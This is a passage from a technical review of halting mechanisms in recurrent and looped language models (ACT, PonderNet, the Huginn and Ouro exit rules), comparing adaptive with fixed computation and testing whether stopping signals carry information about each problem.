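On the artificial tasks, Graves compared networks that could take many steps with networks that took one, so a gain in accuracy could have come from the extra steps or from choosing their number separately for each input. To separate these effects, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto removed the halting unit and repeated the update a fixed number of times in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018). They also used the last state rather than an average. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

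| Task and method | Average steps per item | Training steps to solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, single update | 1 | Not solved |
| Parity, ACT at its fastest-learning setting | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity, fixed repeats | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition, single update | 1 | Not solved |
| Addition, ACT at its fastest-learning setting | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition, fixed repeats | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition, fixed repeats | 5 | 514,000 |

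The fixed networks solved both tasks, and with a suitable number of repeats they learned faster. Two updates were enough for parity however many entries were non-zero, so the growing step counts in Graves's networks reflected the method those networks had learned, not a minimum the task requires. But an experimenter has to find the right number of repeats, since two were enough for parity but not for addition. ACT needs a similar search for τ, and on addition it failed at both the highest and the lowest values that Fojo and colleagues tried.

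The word-prediction results from the talk fit this. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, fell from 44 to 39 both with ACT, which averaged 4.3 steps per word, and with a fixed five steps per word. ACT saved some computation but predicted no better than the fixed five steps.

These comparisons remove the main reason to think the halting unit made Graves's networks more accurate. The unit's value may still have been informative, because a signal can track difficulty closely without improving accuracy if a few steps are enough for every input.

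In other settings, ACT has done better than a fixed number of steps, although not always because it varied the number of steps. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained small networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles with up to 18 steps. Three networks with ACT solved an average of 56.9% of the puzzles, all within about a point of each other. Three networks with a fixed 18 steps averaged 53.4% but ranged from 44.9% to 63.4%. In this comparison, the ACT networks had no ponder cost and took between 16.4 and 18 steps on average, so they hardly varied their running time. Sapunov attributes their consistency to averaging the states. When he introduced a ponder cost gradually, the average fell to 11.4 steps with no loss of accuracy, which is better evidence that the halting unit was useful.

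The clearest gain from choosing when to stop comes from a language model with a learned halting unit and a minimum of two loops. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on mathematics questions was 2.2 percentage points higher with learned halting than with the best fixed number of loops, for a similar amount of computation. In the same model, accuracy was 54.7% with two loops, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. A stopping signal is more useful when too many steps can spoil an answer than it was on parity or addition.

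### From recurrent networks to looped language models

*Universal Transformers* (2018) applied ACT to a looped version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each position in the text has its own running sum, and when a position halts, the network copies its state forward until the other positions have finished. On a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks, adding the halting rule lowered the average error in all four training set-ups, in one case from 8.50% to 7.78%.

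In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same rule for looped language models. A linear layer and a sigmoid turn each position's current state into a halting probability, and the position stops when the sum of its probabilities over successive loops reaches 0.99. However, they did not use the rule to train their main models, which always run four loops. In preliminary experiments they found it unstable, and small changes in the weight of the ponder cost could make every position stop after one loop or run to the maximum. The rule also saves little time when positions in a batch stop at different loops, because the computer has to wait for the slowest.

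Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) measured this sensitivity in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* They trained a language model with 140 million parameters and up to eight loops, using seven different weights for the ponder cost. The table shows the results when a token stops once its running sum reaches 0.9. Prediction error is in bits per byte of text.

| Weight of the ponder cost | Average loops | Prediction error |
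|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 1.203 |
| 0.003 | 7.95–7.98 | 1.203 |
| 0.01 | 7.18 | 1.205 |
| 0.03 | 6.79 | 1.208 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.255 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |

The number of loops varied appreciably between tokens at only two of the seven weights, 0.01 and 0.03. Even at those two, the advantage disappeared once the stopping threshold brought the average down to about 6.5 loops, where a model of the same size without a halting unit did as well or better. At the other weights, the halting unit had in effect learned a fixed number of loops, so the loop count carries little information about any particular token.

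Some current models use the full method. *AdaLoop* (2026), a language model for audio, has the running sum, the remainder and the weighted average, with a maximum of eight loops. Its halting unit receives the user's question as well as the current state, so it can learn that identifying a language takes fewer loops than comparing two pitches. It could therefore choose a suitable number of loops from the type of question alone, without detecting how far the state had progressed.

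### Is the halting value an estimate that no more steps are needed?

Deng and colleagues call the halting probability the model's estimate of "how likely it is that no further loop iterations are needed". They also write that the method lets a model spend more computation where representations are still changing and stop where they have stabilised. The first description is closer to what training encourages, but it doesn't fit how the network uses the number. Whether the second is accurate depends on what the unit learns, since the halting rule doesn't measure how much representations change.

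In Graves's formulation of ACT, the halting values are shares of a total that must add up to 1, so a value can be low simply because several steps each contribute to the average. ACT adds the values to decide when to stop, so four values of 0.25 end the loop, as does a single value of 0.99. If each value were an estimate of the probability that the network had finished, four values of 0.25 would mean that it stopped while still 75% likely to need more steps.

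Training also never gives the unit a correct halting value to learn from. It doesn't run the loop past the stopping point, check whether the answer improves and adjust the halting value to match. The error affects the halting values only because they serve as weights in the average. Deng and colleagues' formulas leave out this average and freeze the state when a position halts, but *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for the rule, includes it. Without the average or some substitute for it, the ponder cost would be the only direct influence on the halting unit, and it always pushes towards stopping sooner.

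Even with the average, the formula compares earlier steps only with the last step that ran, and the halting value at that last step gets no correction. If a network stops after one step on every input, its only halting value is always the last, so the weights of the halting unit stop changing. Training never tests whether a second step would help. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that a halting mechanism also determines which depths receive training. A unit that stops early can therefore make stopping early the right choice, because the network never learns to use later steps well.

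Graves tried a slightly different ponder cost that treated each halting value as a chance of stopping and penalised the expected number of steps. With this cost, the halting values could become almost unrelated to the running time. The networks learned to set the first value just below the threshold, keep the following values at zero and stop much later. If the first value is 0.98 and the network stops at step 10, for example, the expected number of steps is only about 1.2. Read as an estimate, 0.98 would mean that the network almost certainly needed no more steps, but it ran nine more. The networks also made the final state much larger than the first, so that it dominated the average despite its small weight. Deng and colleagues say their cost penalises the expected number of iterations, but they give no formula, so it may be the version that Graves adopted to avoid this problem.

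The halting values also depend on how heavily training penalizes computation. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, raising the weight of the ponder cost from 0.03 to 0.1 cut the average from almost seven loops to one, although the text was equally hard to predict. The halting value is better understood as a learned trade-off between error and the amount of computation. It may carry information about whether more steps would help, as the Wikipedia results suggest, but how much depends on the weight of the ponder cost and on how training went.

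Sapunov's Sudoku networks show how badly training can go. With the halting unit's bias starting at zero, only four of the ten networks with the extra memory this task required learned to solve many puzzles. The other six solved less than 8%, which Sapunov attributes to a tendency to stop early that training could not undo. He retrained three of the six with a starting bias of −3, which makes the first halting values about 0.05 and so begins training with long runs, and they solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles. The failed networks had needed more steps and could have used them, but their halting units had learned to stop too early.

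## PonderNet and a test of what its stopping signal knows

The halting values in adaptive computation time are shares of a total, so it is hard to treat any one of them as an estimate. In *PonderNet*, by Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell of DeepMind, the value is the probability that the network stops at the current step, given that it has not stopped before. In 2026, a team at the University of Almería in Spain tested whether the stopping signal of a network with a similar halting unit contained information about each problem, and whether that information affected the answers.

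### From stopping chances to a distribution over steps

At step n, the network produces a prediction, a new state and a stopping chance λ(n). It reaches step n only if it has not stopped at any earlier step, so the probability that it stops exactly there is

p(n) = λ(n) · (1 − λ(1)) · (1 − λ(2)) · … · (1 − λ(n − 1))

Stopping chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 give the following.

| Step | Stopping chance | Probability of reaching the step | Probability of stopping there |
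|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The last column adds up to 0.91, so there is a 0.09 chance that the network is still running after step 3. If three steps are the limit, one can either add this remainder to the last step, which raises its probability to 0.45, or scale up all three probabilities so that they add up to 1. During training, Banino and colleagues kept the loop running until the total passed 0.95, so this example would need at least a fourth step. ACT would instead add up the three stopping chances, pass its threshold at step 3 and give the steps weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

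The trained network stops at random with these probabilities. It stops after step 1 in 10% of runs, and otherwise goes on to step 2, where it stops half the time. Its answer is the prediction from the step where it stops, with no averaging, so two runs on the same input can differ in both length and answer. The loop runs once for the whole input, not once per item as in ACT, so the halting unit has no later states to influence. Removing that unit would not change any state up to the stopping point.

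### What training rewards

Where ACT measures the error of an averaged output, PonderNet measures the error L(n) of each step's prediction and averages the errors:

expected error = Σ p(n) · L(n)

Suppose that the errors at the three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and that step 3 takes the remainder. The expected error is then 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.315. A slightly higher stopping chance at step n makes more runs end there instead of continuing. Per unit of increase, the expected error changes by

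(probability of reaching step n) · (L(n) − expected error if the network continues)

At step 2, stopping gives an error of 0.4 and continuing gives 0.1, a difference of 0.3. Multiplying this by 0.9 gives 0.27, which is positive, so training lowers the stopping chance. Because training compares stopping with continuing, the stopping chance is a better candidate than ACT's value as an estimate of whether more steps would help. It still involves no measure of how much the state is changing.

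On its own, this rule would push every stopping chance towards 0 or 1, depending on which option has the lower average error for states like the current one. A second term in the loss pulls against this. It penalises any departure from a geometric distribution, which is the distribution that results from the same stopping chance at every step:

total loss = expected error + β · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p(n) · ln(p(n)/q(n)), where q(n) is the geometric probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With a constant stopping chance of 0.5 and a limit of three steps, the geometric probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The divergence of the example's probabilities, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, from these is about 0.55. Banino and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the penalty would add only about 0.005 to the expected error of 0.315.

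The experimenter chooses the constant chance, and its inverse is the average number of steps that the penalty favours, so a chance of 0.1 favours ten steps. The penalty also keeps some probability on every step, so later steps receive some training even if the network usually stops early. Because the stopping chance partly reflects the penalty, a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that the answer has a 50% chance of being right.

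### Early successes and later failures

Banino and colleagues first tried the method on Graves's parity task, where it was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. The network ended up taking about three steps even when the penalty favoured ten, and it failed only when the penalty favoured roughly one.

They then trained PonderNet on longer inputs with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96. It took five steps on average, almost twice as many as before, and its accuracy was almost perfect, while ACT did no better than guessing. They did not compare PonderNet with a network that always took five steps, so the result doesn't show whether the network benefited from adjusting the number of steps or just from having enough of them.

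On bAbI, the question-answering tasks already used to test Universal Transformers, a transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for a Universal Transformer with ACT. Both solved all 20 tasks, and the errors varied between runs by more than this difference. The difference in computation was clearer, with PonderNet taking 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer 10,161. Another test required inferring that two images belonged together because each had appeared with the same third image. PonderNet was right 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the Universal Transformer.

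Later researchers have had trouble with PonderNet. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes a PonderNet-style network for binary addition that was sensitive to the order of the training data and often put nearly all the halting probability on one step. In the *RecurTrace* experiments, both ACT and PonderNet halting collapsed to a single loop when the researchers added them to a language model whose other weights were frozen. This happened at every penalty strength they tried, but they note that this result doesn't count against training the whole network together, as Banino and colleagues did.

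The expected error may contribute to such failures. It gives little weight to steps the halting unit rarely chooses, so training does little to improve them. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in looped language models, where early steps became usable only with a penalty ten times as strong as Banino and colleagues' 0.01.

### What the state and the stopping signal contain

In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with 4 to 6 million parameters, each feeding a recurrent block that could run for up to 24 steps. The networks had to combine a sequence of shuffles of five objects and report the objects' final order. The result depends on the order of the shuffles, so a network can't just count how often each one occurs.

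They first checked that the recurrent state carried the computation. In a state-swap test, they took the state from the middle of a run on one problem and put it into a run on a second problem. If the answer depends on the state, the second run should give the first problem's answer. It did so in 83% to 92% of cases, and it never gave the second problem's answer. The answer also became easier to read from the state as the loop ran, with readout fidelity rising from 0.5 to between 0.85 and 0.89.

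These results cover one of two families of shuffles. Only two of the three networks trained on that family passed an earlier check that they were computing step by step. All the networks trained on the other family, in which each shuffle swaps two neighbouring objects, failed this check, and the researchers draw no conclusions about reasoning from them.

To test whether stopping was informed, the researchers next measured the stopping signal's AUC (area under the curve), which describes how well a signal separates two groups, such as right and wrong answers. If one case is picked at random from each group, the AUC is the probability that the signal is higher for the case where it should be. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if a signal is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three right answers and 0.6 and 0.2 for two wrong ones, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly,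 so its AUC is 0.83. The stopping signal's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.90.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The networks first failed all twelve preregistered tests, and a ceiling effect inverted one early AUC. The passing scores came after the researchers applied remedies assigned in advance and repeated the certification. Long sequences of shuffles are also harder than short ones, so a signal that reflected only problem length could score well above 0.5.

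### Whether the history of the signal helps

The way the stopping signal changes from step to step might be more informative than its last value. In a companion paper, *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026), the same team recorded the stopping probability at each step along with four other quantities: the margin of the leading answer, how evenly the network spread its predictions, whether the leading answer had changed, and how fast the state was moving. Because the state's speed measures convergence, the experiment also tested whether a record of settling helps predict success.

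The researchers trained a probe, a separate model, to predict from these quantities whether the network would succeed. Its AUC was only 0.0007 higher with the full record than with the values from the last step alone, with an interval from −0.0065 to 0.0079. They had decided beforehand to count only an improvement of at least 0.03.

A result like this means little if the probe can't detect anything, so they also planted artificial signals in the record to test it. The probe detected one worth 0.026, slightly below the threshold. The same check had shown that an earlier version of the probe lost about 0.018 of AUC to overfitting, which could have hidden a small effect.

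Arrabal-Campos and colleagues suggest that the history adds nothing because it produced the current state, so whatever matters is still present at the last step. The companion paper calls this a mechanism "we propose rather than demonstrate". Convergence could still be informative, because the values from the last step included the state's latest speed. But the extra detail in a full trajectory, such as the rate of settling, did not help predict success here.

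### An advantage that came from averaging

If a network's stopping is informed, the network should do better when it chooses how many steps to take than when it takes the same number on every problem. The first comparison, which tested twelve trained networks on 16,000 problems, seemed to confirm this. The networks' own stopping scored 0.430 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a rule that allocated steps uniformly.

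They then forced the loop to run on each problem for the number of steps the halting unit had set for it, rounded to a whole number. This should have preserved the advantage if the unit's step counts were responsible for it, but the gain over uniform allocation fell to 0.047. The researchers at first attributed the 0.383 drop to the loss of the benefit of letting the network run freely, but an audit showed that this explanation was wrong.

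The two kinds of run had produced their answers in different ways. When the network stopped by itself, its output layer received a mixture of the states from all the steps, each weighted by its stopping probability. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the mixture would be

0.10 · x(1) + 0.45 · x(2) + 0.45 · x(3)

where x(n) is the state at step n. Training had used only mixtures of this kind. When the researchers forced the number of steps, the output layer received the single state at the end, which it had never learned to decode. PonderNet itself doesn't have this problem, because it trains each step's prediction separately and answers from one step.

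To separate the possible causes, the researchers recorded the states from the free runs and calculated each type of answer from the same recordings.

| Source of the apparent advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Reading a mixture of states instead of one state | 0.383 |
| Using the number of steps chosen for each problem | 0.047 |
| Letting the loop run freely instead of forcing its length | 0.000 |
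| Total | 0.430 |

The result is zero because a forced run passes through exactly the same states as a free one. Since an experimenter can override the halting unit's decision about when to stop without changing those states, the unit fits the definition of a separate monitor, even though the answer depends on the weights it supplies.

Even the 0.047 gain may overstate the value of the unit's choices. The networks averaged 5.47 steps when they stopped by themselves, about 9% more than the uniform rule's five, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

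Averaging can distort comparisons in larger networks too. When Wu and colleagues read only the last state of language models trained on mixtures, prediction error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte, nearly as much as the difference between their smallest and largest models. Error did not rise in models trained with PonderNet's separate errors.

### Exchanging the stopping distributions

The audit did not establish whether the halting unit's choices mattered when every answer came from a mixture. To find out, the researchers kept the recorded states and gave each problem the stopping distribution that the network had computed for a different problem. For example, a problem with stopping probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 might receive another problem's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This swap keeps the average number of steps over all problems the same, but the weights are no longer related to the problem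 they are applied to.

This lowered the score by only 0.0011, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0019. A second random exchange lowered it by 0.0006, too little to distinguish from zero. The exchange had changed the weights substantially, shifting each problem's expected number of steps by 1.44 on average. Random pairing should produce a shift of about that size, since the standard deviation between problems was 1.26.

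The overall shape of the distribution mattered far more. Flat weights with the same average number of steps lowered the score by 0.267. The network had therefore learned a weighting that suited its problems overall, and adjusting it to each problem added almost no benefit.

The choice of depth made a difference of 0.047 when the answer came from one state and 0.0011 when it came from a mixture. The two comparisons differ in other ways, but averaging probably explains part of the gap. A mixture spreads its weight over several steps, so it is likely to include useful states even with another problem's weights, whereas an answer from a single state depends entirely on the step at which the loop stops.

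### Carrying information and making a difference

A signal carries information about success if an observer can use it to predict success, whether or not the network's use of it makes a difference. The stopping signal's AUC suggests that it carried such information, and the network did use the signal, since flattening the weights did serious damage. But the signal's information about individual problems made almost no difference to the answers.

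Suppose, for example, that a network solves half of its problems by step 3, keeps those answers from then on, and never solves the other half. A signal that separated the two halves perfectly would have an AUC of 1, but distributing the steps after the third differently would not change the number of correct answers. The signal would be useful if the network could decline to answer, as the simulated rat in Insabato's model could give up waiting for a reward. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues scored only the answers, so their exchange test could not detect this benefit.

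They conclude that "the posterior neither knows nor acts", where the posterior is what the halting unit detects while the network runs. The exchange test supports the claim about acting but not the claim about knowing, which conflicts with their own AUC unless the AUC result doesn't hold up.

Their experiments with stakes show a similar gap. On average, 15% of the problems counted eight times as much as the others, and markers in the input identified them perfectly. When each answer came from a single state, an explicit rule that used the stakes to allocate steps scored 0.151 higher than one that used only difficulty. When the researchers used the stakes to adjust the network's own stopping, where the answer comes from a mixture, the score rose by only 0.0002.

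Training did not lead the network to use the stakes either. The researchers connected a predictor of the stakes, with an AUC of 0.95, to the halting mechanism, but the number of steps still had almost no correlation with the stakes (−0.01). The training loss did not depend on the stakes, so using them would not have lowered it.

### How far the result extends

Arrabal-Campos and colleagues point out that their networks are small and their problems artificial. The audit applies to halting units whose output layer trains on a mixture, and other designs could behave differently. They added the audit after reviewers asked for more controls, so it was not part of the original plan. The twelve networks come from six random seeds with two training runs each, so the intervals are too narrow if runs with the same seed resemble each other.

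Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a larger effect in other designs. They took a language model trained with PonderNet's separate errors and a strong penalty, and shuffled its chosen loop counts among tokens. This raised prediction error by 0.008 bits per byte, which removed about two-fifths of the model's advantage over one without a halting unit.

A more basic limit is that the number of steps per problem hardly mattered in these tasks, so even a perfect stopping signal might have helped little. The researchers could check this by calculating the best possible allocation of steps from the recorded states and the correct answers. If that allocation also gained only about 0.001, the exchange test would be better evidence about the task than about the signal.

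The researchers tried to create a task where allocation would matter more. The network had to follow a chain of links from one item to another and report how many links it had followed, a number it could not determine until it reached the end. The small networks failed to learn this in three attempts. The researchers then gave the task to an existing language model with 14 billion parameters and measured its computation by the length of its written reasoning. Better allocation could gain at most 0.278 on this task, compared with 0.055 on a set of arithmetic problems. But the language model had no halting unit, so the stopping signal remains untested on a task where better allocation could help more.

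## Measured convergence and learned exit gates in looped language models

The exchange test used small networks and artificial problems, whereas Huginn and Ouro are looped language models with billions of parameters that process ordinary text. A programmed rule stops Huginn when its predictions have almost stopped changing, and a trained exit gate stops Ouro.

*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. Input layers turn the text into a starting state, a block of shared layers updates this state several times, and output layers use the result to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some models leave out the separate input and output layers. Each token has its own state, and attention lets a token's update draw on the states of earlier tokens.

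### Huginn's rule

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and a loop of four layers. The state starts at random, and every loop receives the text again. During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random, averaging about 32, and measured the error only after the last loop. The training objective did not reward settling or stopping early.

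They added the stopping rule afterwards. After each loop, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new prediction and the previous one, and it stops the looping when the divergence falls below 0.0005. If only two tokens are possible and the probability of one rises from 70% to 71%, the divergence is about 0.0002 and the looping stops. If the probability rises to 72% instead, the divergence is about 0.001 and the looping continues.

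Huginn stopped earliest on questions about high-school mathematics and took 3.5 more steps on average on questions about moral scenarios. Both sets of questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which Huginn scored 31% with 32 loops, compared with 25% for guessing, so a longer run doesn't indicate a better answer. On a conversation test, stopping early lowered the score only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

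The number of steps also depends on where the state starts. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, the average fell by one or two steps. The weights were the same in both cases, so this is close to a clean test of the effect of starting distance. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad couldn't provide such a test because their models were trained separately. A token can therefore finish sooner from a better starting state, even if the token is no easier.

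A stopping decision can also affect later tokens. If a token stops after five loops, it has no state for the sixth, so a later token that runs longer has to read its fifth-loop state instead. A false signal would then change the states later tokens read, as well as the current prediction.

The rule compares only predictions, and the state itself doesn't always converge. Geiping and colleagues ran the loop 128 times on a few examples and tracked each token's state. Many states converged to a point. The state for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette orbited, and the state for the word "wrong" in another question drifted in one direction, which the researchers suggest could help the model count its loops. The states for three identical dots in the same passage behaved in three different ways. An orbiting state can still satisfy the stopping rule if its movement has little effect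 on the prediction.

### Ouro's exit gate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and up to four loops. After each loop, the exit gate computes a weighted sum of the state's values and turns it into a chance of stopping. These chances combine into a distribution over loops, as in PonderNet. Ouro stops at the first loop where the total probability of having stopped reaches a user-chosen threshold, rather than stopping at random. With stopping chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.10, then 0.55, then 0.91, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops and a threshold of 0.9 after three.

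The first stage of training adjusts the gate and the language model together. Like PonderNet, it minimises the expected error over the loops plus a penalty, but this penalty is for unequal exit probabilities. Without it, the gate would shift probability towards later loops because they usually predict better. Those loops would then receive more training and improve further, until the gate always chose the last one. PonderNet's geometric penalty would also spread the probability, but it favours early stopping, and Zhu and colleagues wanted no built-in preference for any depth.

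The second stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate. For each token, the researchers calculate how much loop t reduced the prediction error compared with the loop before it, counting any increase as zero. They turn this improvement I into a target for the gate's chance of continuing:

target = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where σ is the sigmoid. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, so the gate learns to continue. This supplies what adaptive computation time lacked, a comparison between the error with and without another step. The gate itself never receives the error, which depends on the correct next token, and has to estimate the improvement from the state.

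When a loop brings no improvement, the formula sets the target probability of continuing to σ(−0.25), or about 0.44. A gate that matched its targets perfectly would therefore never give a stopping chance above 0.56, even after a useless loop, so its value can't be read as the probability that the model has finished. The target for loop t also depends on the improvement from loop t, although the decision is whether to run loop t + 1. This works if improvements shrink steadily, but if the third loop does nothing for a token and the fourth would correct its prediction, the target favours stopping too soon.

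Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored about 66% with the gate trained in both stages and about 64% with the gate trained only in the first. They also tried a rule that stops looping when the distance between successive states falls below a threshold. At an average of two to three loops, this rule scored within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate.

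### Which states settle

Huang and colleagues applied their 2% threshold to each token in Huginn separately. Tokens in the same passage settled after different numbers of loops, and some settled before tokens that came earlier in the text. The rank correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14, so position explains about 2% of the variation in rank. This nearly rules out position as the cause but doesn't show what the cause is. Training doesn't directly explain the differences either, because it used the same number of loops for every token in a passage.

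A token's settling time may partly reflect earlier tokens, because its update uses their states, and while those are changing, they can keep its own state changing. Huang and colleagues prove that if the earlier states converge and the token's own update is a contraction, the token reaches the same fixed point as it would if the earlier states had been final from the start. The number of loops it takes can still differ.

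Huang and colleagues also write that Huginn's states approach fixed points and Ouro's do not. They count approximately stationary states as fixed points, so a small orbit could qualify if each step stayed below the threshold. Their evidence for the contrast is a test involving the models' caches. A language model caches values for each token to use when processing later tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop. If the states have settled, the sets from the last few loops are nearly the same, and the final set can replace the others. In the test they cite, this replacement barely affected Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems but made Ouro's collapse.

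Zhu and colleagues, however, found that keeping only the final set while Ouro wrote its answer only lowered its accuracy on the same collection of problems from 78.92% to 78.85%. Sharing a set between loops while Ouro read the question lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The two groups may have treated the question differently, so the cache test is not decisive.

Running Ouro for more loops gives more direct evidence of whether its state settles. At a fixed point, another loop would change nothing, so accuracy would stay the same. The smaller model scored 67.5% on MMLU with four loops and 64.5% with eight. A version of the larger model trained for reasoning fell from 76% to 39% on olympiad problems. These answers are long, so small changes in each prediction can add up. But the larger base model scored almost the same with four loops (79.6%) and eight (79.5%) on HellaSwag,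 a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Some states may therefore have settled, but many had not.

Whether a looped model has a fixed point to reach depends on how it was trained. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. The extra loops raised perplexity by more than 25% when training had traced errors back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had traced them back through only the last two. Huginn's training traced errors back through at most eight loops and varied the total number of loops, which penalises states that drift after giving a good prediction.

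If Ouro's states generally don't reach a fixed point within four loops, its gate can't be detecting that they have. The gate could still respond to the state slowing down, and the success of the distance rule suggests that the size of the latest change is informative. But Ouro's training rewards the gate for tracking prediction error, whether or not the state is slowing.

### How a gate shapes the states it reads

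The gate's probabilities determine where Ouro stops, and in the first stage of training they also set how much each loop's error counts. If a model trained this way stops badly, the cause may be the gate or the states the gate helped produce.

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, by Andrei Cristian Popescu, Haitz Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Pietro Liò of the University of Cambridge, separates these two explanations. The researchers trained small looped networks, with four layers and up to six loops, on arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each expression had up to ten operations, with the operator written first. For example, "+ × 5 6 3" means 5 × 6 + 3, which is 33, so the answer is 10.

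The researchers trained some networks together with an exit gate. They trained others without one, multiplying the error at each of the six loops by a fixed weight. One set of weights treated all loops equally. Another favoured early loops, with weights of about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, where the last loop takes the remainder. After training, the researchers gave the networks without gates a confidence rule that stops looping when the margin between the two leading answers is large enough. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy.

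| Weights on the loops in training | What stops the loop | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring early loops | Margin between answers | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Learned, with a penalty favouring early loops | Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Learned, with a penalty favouring early loops | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |
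| Fixed, equal | Margin between answers | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Learned, with a penalty favouring equal use | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| Learned, with a penalty favouring equal use | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |

The comparison somewhat favours the gates, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each type of gate but used the same confidence rule throughout. Choosing a depth for each expression also reduced the number of loops needed. With the confidence rule, the network trained with more weight on early loops needed 1.38 loops to reach 95%, compared with 2.50 when it ran the same number on every input.

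The gates responded to difficulty by assigning later exits to expressions with more operations. But a later exit helps only if the later state gives a better answer. One network with a gate was right on 75.4% of expressions when the gate stopped it, after an average of 1.59 loops, and on 76.1% when it ran all six. Stopping early lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and nearly all of the errors would have remained whatever the gate did.

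To test this explanation, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new gates to their states. A new gate could choose when to stop but couldn't alter any state or prediction. The new gates fitted to a network trained with fixed weights came close to the final loop's accuracy after far fewer loops, but those fitted to networks that had trained with a gate did no better than the original gates. Since the new gates were of the same kind in both cases, this is good evidence that joint training had damaged the states.

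They also compared two ways of training the new gates. Gates trained on improvements from one loop to the next, as in Ouro's second stage, stopped later than gates trained on PonderNet's expected error and gave no better results. Zhu and colleagues found that their second stage helped, but they compared it with the first-stage gate, not with a gate further trained in another way, so some of the gain could have come from training the gate again on states that no longer changed.

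The damage may depend on the task. When Popescu and colleagues trained networks on parity, the odd-or-even task that Graves had used, a linear gate reached 98.8% accuracy with an average of 1.42 loops. A confidence rule on a network with fixed weights reached 99.0% with an average of 1.24. Both loop averages varied between training runs by more than the difference between them.

A stopping unit can shape a network's states even if its own training signal never reaches them. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, the unit chooses a loop at random from a learned distribution, and the network trains only on the prediction at that loop. The unit learns from the resulting error, but the researchers block its training signal from changing the rest of the network. Its choices still determine which states receive training. The researchers trained the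 networks on problems shorter than 20 items and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. On binary addition, learned stopping gave 39.2% accuracy, compared with 29.6% when the researchers chose training depths at random near the length of the problem. It also did better on two of the other three tasks. On copying a sequence, it did worse, scoring 41.3% against 54.4%, with little variation between runs.

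### An answer that is ready before the state settles

Popescu and colleagues also compared rules based on confidence with rules based on measured convergence, using the same arithmetic network for all of them. The network had been trained with fixed weights favouring early loops, and its accuracy on the test expressions after six loops rounded to 100.0%.

| What stops the loop | Average loops | Accuracy | Time per expression (milliseconds) |
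|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, always six loops | 6.00 | 100.0% | 0.066 |
| Probability of the leading answer | 1.26 | 100.0% | 0.049 |
| Margin between the two leading answers | 1.26 | 100.0% | 0.051 |
| Change in the prediction | 2.32 | 99.9% | 0.060 |
| Change in the state | 5.80 | 99.5% | 0.074 |

The confidence rules averaged 1.26 loops, so they stopped at least 74% of the expressions after a single loop. A convergence rule compares each loop with the previous one, so it can't stop before the second. This accounts for most of the gap between the confidence rules and the rule that measures changes in the prediction, which stopped soon after it could.

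It doesn't account for the 5.80 loops. The prediction had usually stopped changing by the second or third loop, while the state kept moving almost to the end. The output layer turns a large state into scores for a few answers, so the state can move a long way without changing which score is highest. Training had rewarded correct answers at every loop, but not keeping the state still. Stopping once the state settled saved so little computation that the time spent checking made the network slower than running all six loops.

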